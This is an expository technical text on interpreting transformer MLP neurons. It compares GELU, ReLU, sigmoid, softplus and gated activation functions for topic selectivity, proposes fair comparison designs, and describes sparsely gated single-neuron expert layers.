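Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on 100 texts about football, −4 on 100 texts about tax law and 0 on 800 others. If we ignore the sign, only half of its strong activations are on football texts, so it looks polysemantic. If we rank texts by activation, only football appears at the top and we miss the response to tax law. If we score the positive and negative parts separately, each has a precision of 100 per cent, the positive part for football and the negative part for tax law.

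Positive and negative activations have to be separated before averaging over tokens, because they cancel out in a mean. Tang and colleagues' firing-rate score also loses this distinction, because it counts a gated neuron as firing whenever its gate is positive. It would treat the neuron's responses to the football and tax-law texts as the same.

Which pole is positive is arbitrary. If we reverse the signs of both w_in and w_out, the activation changes sign but the neuron adds exactly the same vector to the residual stream. A football neuron in one training run may therefore correspond to a neuron with a negative football pole in another, so a search for matching neurons has to consider both signs.

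### Why GELU results may not carry over

The second reading vector can make a gated neuron more specific. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), Gerstner and Schütze examined 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen. The two reading vectors were nearly at right angles in most neurons, but in several neurons they studied closely, both vectors seemed to detect the same concept, a pattern they call double checking.

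In two dimensions, let w_gate = (1, 0), w_in = (0, 1) and the concept be (1, 1). The reading vectors are perpendicular, but each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the concept. A neuron with one reading vector responds to half of all directions, while this gated neuron has a strong positive response only in the quarter where both coordinates are positive. A gated football neuron could, for example, detect match vocabulary with one vector and club names with the other, and so not respond strongly to a chess report that mentions a match but no club. Nobody has tested whether topic neurons work this way.

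What neurons do at each depth also seems to differ between activation functions. Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's output vector with its reading vectors. Among neurons where these are clearly related, the most common type in the early-middle layers of all 12 models adds more of the direction that w_in reads, or of one close to it. In the last few layers, neurons tend more towards removing what they read. Earlier studies instead found such neurons mainly in the earlier layers of GPT-2, and the OPT neurons that suppress the tokens they detect are also in early layers.

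Steering a gated model by raising a football neuron's activation may strengthen the model's representation of football if the neuron is in a middle layer, but weaken it if the neuron is in one of the last layers. If w_in · r is negative, a middle-layer neuron that adds what it reads will push the residual stream further in the negative direction. The study measured weights, not the effects of interventions, so the effect of any particular neuron would still need to be tested.

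Negative activations are also far more important in gated models. In GELU models they never fall below −0.17, and Gurnee and colleagues treated GELU as practically the same as ReLU. Oskin studied twelve models trained by others and found that, in the gated ones, nearly half of the components carrying a prediction had negative activations. Most of the earlier studies considered only high activations when searching for topic neurons, an approach that could miss much of what a gated model uses.

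The 2026 estimates that most neuron poles have one main function come from gated models, while OpenAI's low figures from 2023 come from GPT-2 XL, which uses GELU. The gated models are also larger and trained on more data, and by 2026 researchers had much better language models to write the descriptions, so the difference cannot be attributed to the activation function alone.

### Comparisons that change only the function

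Oskin's models come closer to isolating the effect of the activation function. All have 12 layers and the same width, training data and schedule, but each uses GELU, ReLU, sigmoid or softplus. Sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1. Softplus, log(1 + eˣ), is a smooth version of ReLU that never reaches zero. Of the four, only GELU ever falls as its input rises.

To measure how easy a neuron was to read, Oskin placed each of 512 candidate tokens at a fixed position in many texts and recorded the neuron's average activation. Oskin also used the weights to predict separately which tokens should activate it most. The score in the last column is the overlap between the predicted and actual top eight tokens. The middle column gives accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Ranges are across training runs.

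| Activation function | LAMBADA accuracy | Overlap in top eight |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 24.8–27.4% | 34–38% |
| Sigmoid | 24.3–27.4% | 67–71% |
| Softplus | 22.4–26.9% | 71–75% |
| ReLU | 20.8–21.9% | 76–80% |

ReLU neurons were the easiest to interpret, but the ReLU models were clearly worse at language. Their neurons also responded to fewer tokens, about 2.5 each on average, compared with about 6 for sigmoid neurons. Oskin suggests that discarding all negative inputs limits what the model can express.

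The GELU comparison is confounded because the attention heads in the other three kinds of model also pass their values through a sigmoid. Oskin therefore took trained GELU models, kept their weights and neuron inputs fixed, and changed only the function applied to those inputs before averaging. After correction for chance, the average inputs predicted the top eight tokens with 67 per cent agreement when the function was GELU and at least 96 per cent when it was sigmoid or softplus. For the top 32 tokens, agreement fell to 55 per cent with GELU and stayed about the same with the others. GELU's reversal of negative inputs therefore makes a neuron harder to read from its weights, even within the same model.

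All of this concerns token-level selectivity. A neuron could score perfectly by responding to "striker", "keeper" and "penalty" wherever they occur, even if it doesn't respond to football as a topic. A neuron that does respond to the topic could score badly, because its activation depends more on the whole passage than on the token at one position.

Two other studies from 2026 make controlled comparisons outside ordinary language. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small gated transformers on tasks such as modular addition, with either GELU (GEGLU) or Swish (SwiGLU) in the gate. The neurons were almost equally specialised in the two versions, and so were the experts in a mixture-of-experts design. This suggests that the choice between GEGLU and SwiGLU matters little for selectivity, but the evidence is weak because the tasks involved no topics.

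*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) compares ReLU, GELU and two gated functions in MLPs trained on clustered data, and defines a score that would also suit topics:

monosemanticity = activation energy on the neuron's own cluster / activation energy on all clusters

With 50 equally common clusters, an unselective neuron scores 1/50. A score above one half means most of the neuron's activity comes from one cluster. To use the score for language, a researcher could replace the clusters with equal amounts of text on 50 topics. If energy means the squared activation, the score ignores sign, so a neuron that is positive on football and negative on tax law would score about one half. For gated neurons, it would again be better to score positive and negative activations separately.

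### A fair test for topics and sentiment

Neel Nanda trained pairs of toy language models, one with GELU and one with SoLU, from the same starting weights and with the training data in the same order. These pairs are a good starting point for comparing the two activation functions. Researchers could run both models in a pair on texts labelled for topic or sentiment, compare their most selective neurons and the share of neurons that are selective, and check whether both models have neurons selective for the same topics.

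Comparing GELU with SoLU requires more than one pair of models, because training runs differ even when the activation function is the same. In GPT-2 Medium, only about 1.3 per cent of neurons had close counterparts in copies trained from other starting weights. A difference between GELU and SoLU models would have to be larger than the differences among several GELU runs before it could be attributed to the activation function.

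The models should also be about equally good at predicting text, because neurons can seem more selective, and so easier to interpret, in a model that has learned less. Three of Oskin's eight GELU runs trained badly, and their overlap scores were 41 to 49 per cent, higher than those of all five successful runs.

A gated model can match an ungated one of the same width in number of neurons or number of weights, but not both, because a gated neuron has three weight vectors instead of two. At a width of 768, a GELU layer with 3,072 neurons has 2 × 3,072 × 768 weights, or about 4.7 million. A SwiGLU layer with the same number of weights has only 2,048 neurons, but 4,096 poles. If each layer had 100 football neurons, the share would be 3.3 per cent in the GELU model and 4.9 per cent in the gated one, so a fair report would give both the number and the share. Splitting the poles also makes a high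 score by luck more likely, so the shuffled-label baseline has to include the same split.

The scoring rule needs to treat the activation functions alike. Negative GELU values should not change the order of texts that don't activate the neuron, and SoLU models need scores from both before and after the LayerNorm. Du and colleagues' paired texts would be a suitable test set for sentiment. Ablating the highest-scoring neurons in each model would also help.

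### Neurons without an activation function

A more radical design removes the activation function altogether. In June 2026, Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced each MLP layer with a large pool of single neurons and a small network that chooses a few of them for each token. In effect, every neuron is its own expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The layer's output is

output = sum over the chosen neurons of g × (w_in · r) × w_out

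where g is the weight that the choosing network gives to each neuron. The layer has several parallel pools and chooses eight neurons from each. In the largest models, fewer than 0.1 per cent of the layer's parameters are active on a token.

Here the network selects which neurons fire, and the rest contribute exactly zero. This selection serves as the activation function. Without it, the layer would be a matrix multiplication, and its individual neurons would be no more worth studying than the coordinates of the residual stream.

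Adding an activation function made the models worse. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 18.2 without one, 21.1 with ReLU, 20.8 with GELU and 20.6 with Swish. The design also did well against ordinary GELU and SwiGLU layers with equal computing budgets.

Schug studied interpretability in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. The set of neurons selected at each token, together with their weights, identifies the computation that the layer performs there, so Schug looked for tokens with similar sets. Names such as "Lily" and "Tom" had similar sets, and the set for "dog" resembled those for other animals. The closest matches for "wore" had no apparent connection to it. Replacing the sets at particular positions affected the model's recall of facts, which suggests that the model uses these sets.

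These results concern groups of neurons, mostly grouped by the current word. To find a topic neuron in such a model, a researcher would have to check whether the network selects it throughout a football report, including on words like "the". High selectivity could also come from the choosing network rather than from the neuron's own reading vector, as inneratom-ai found for the router in larger mixture-of-experts models. Scoring w_in · r on every token, whether or not the neuron is selected, would distinguish these two sources of selectivity.
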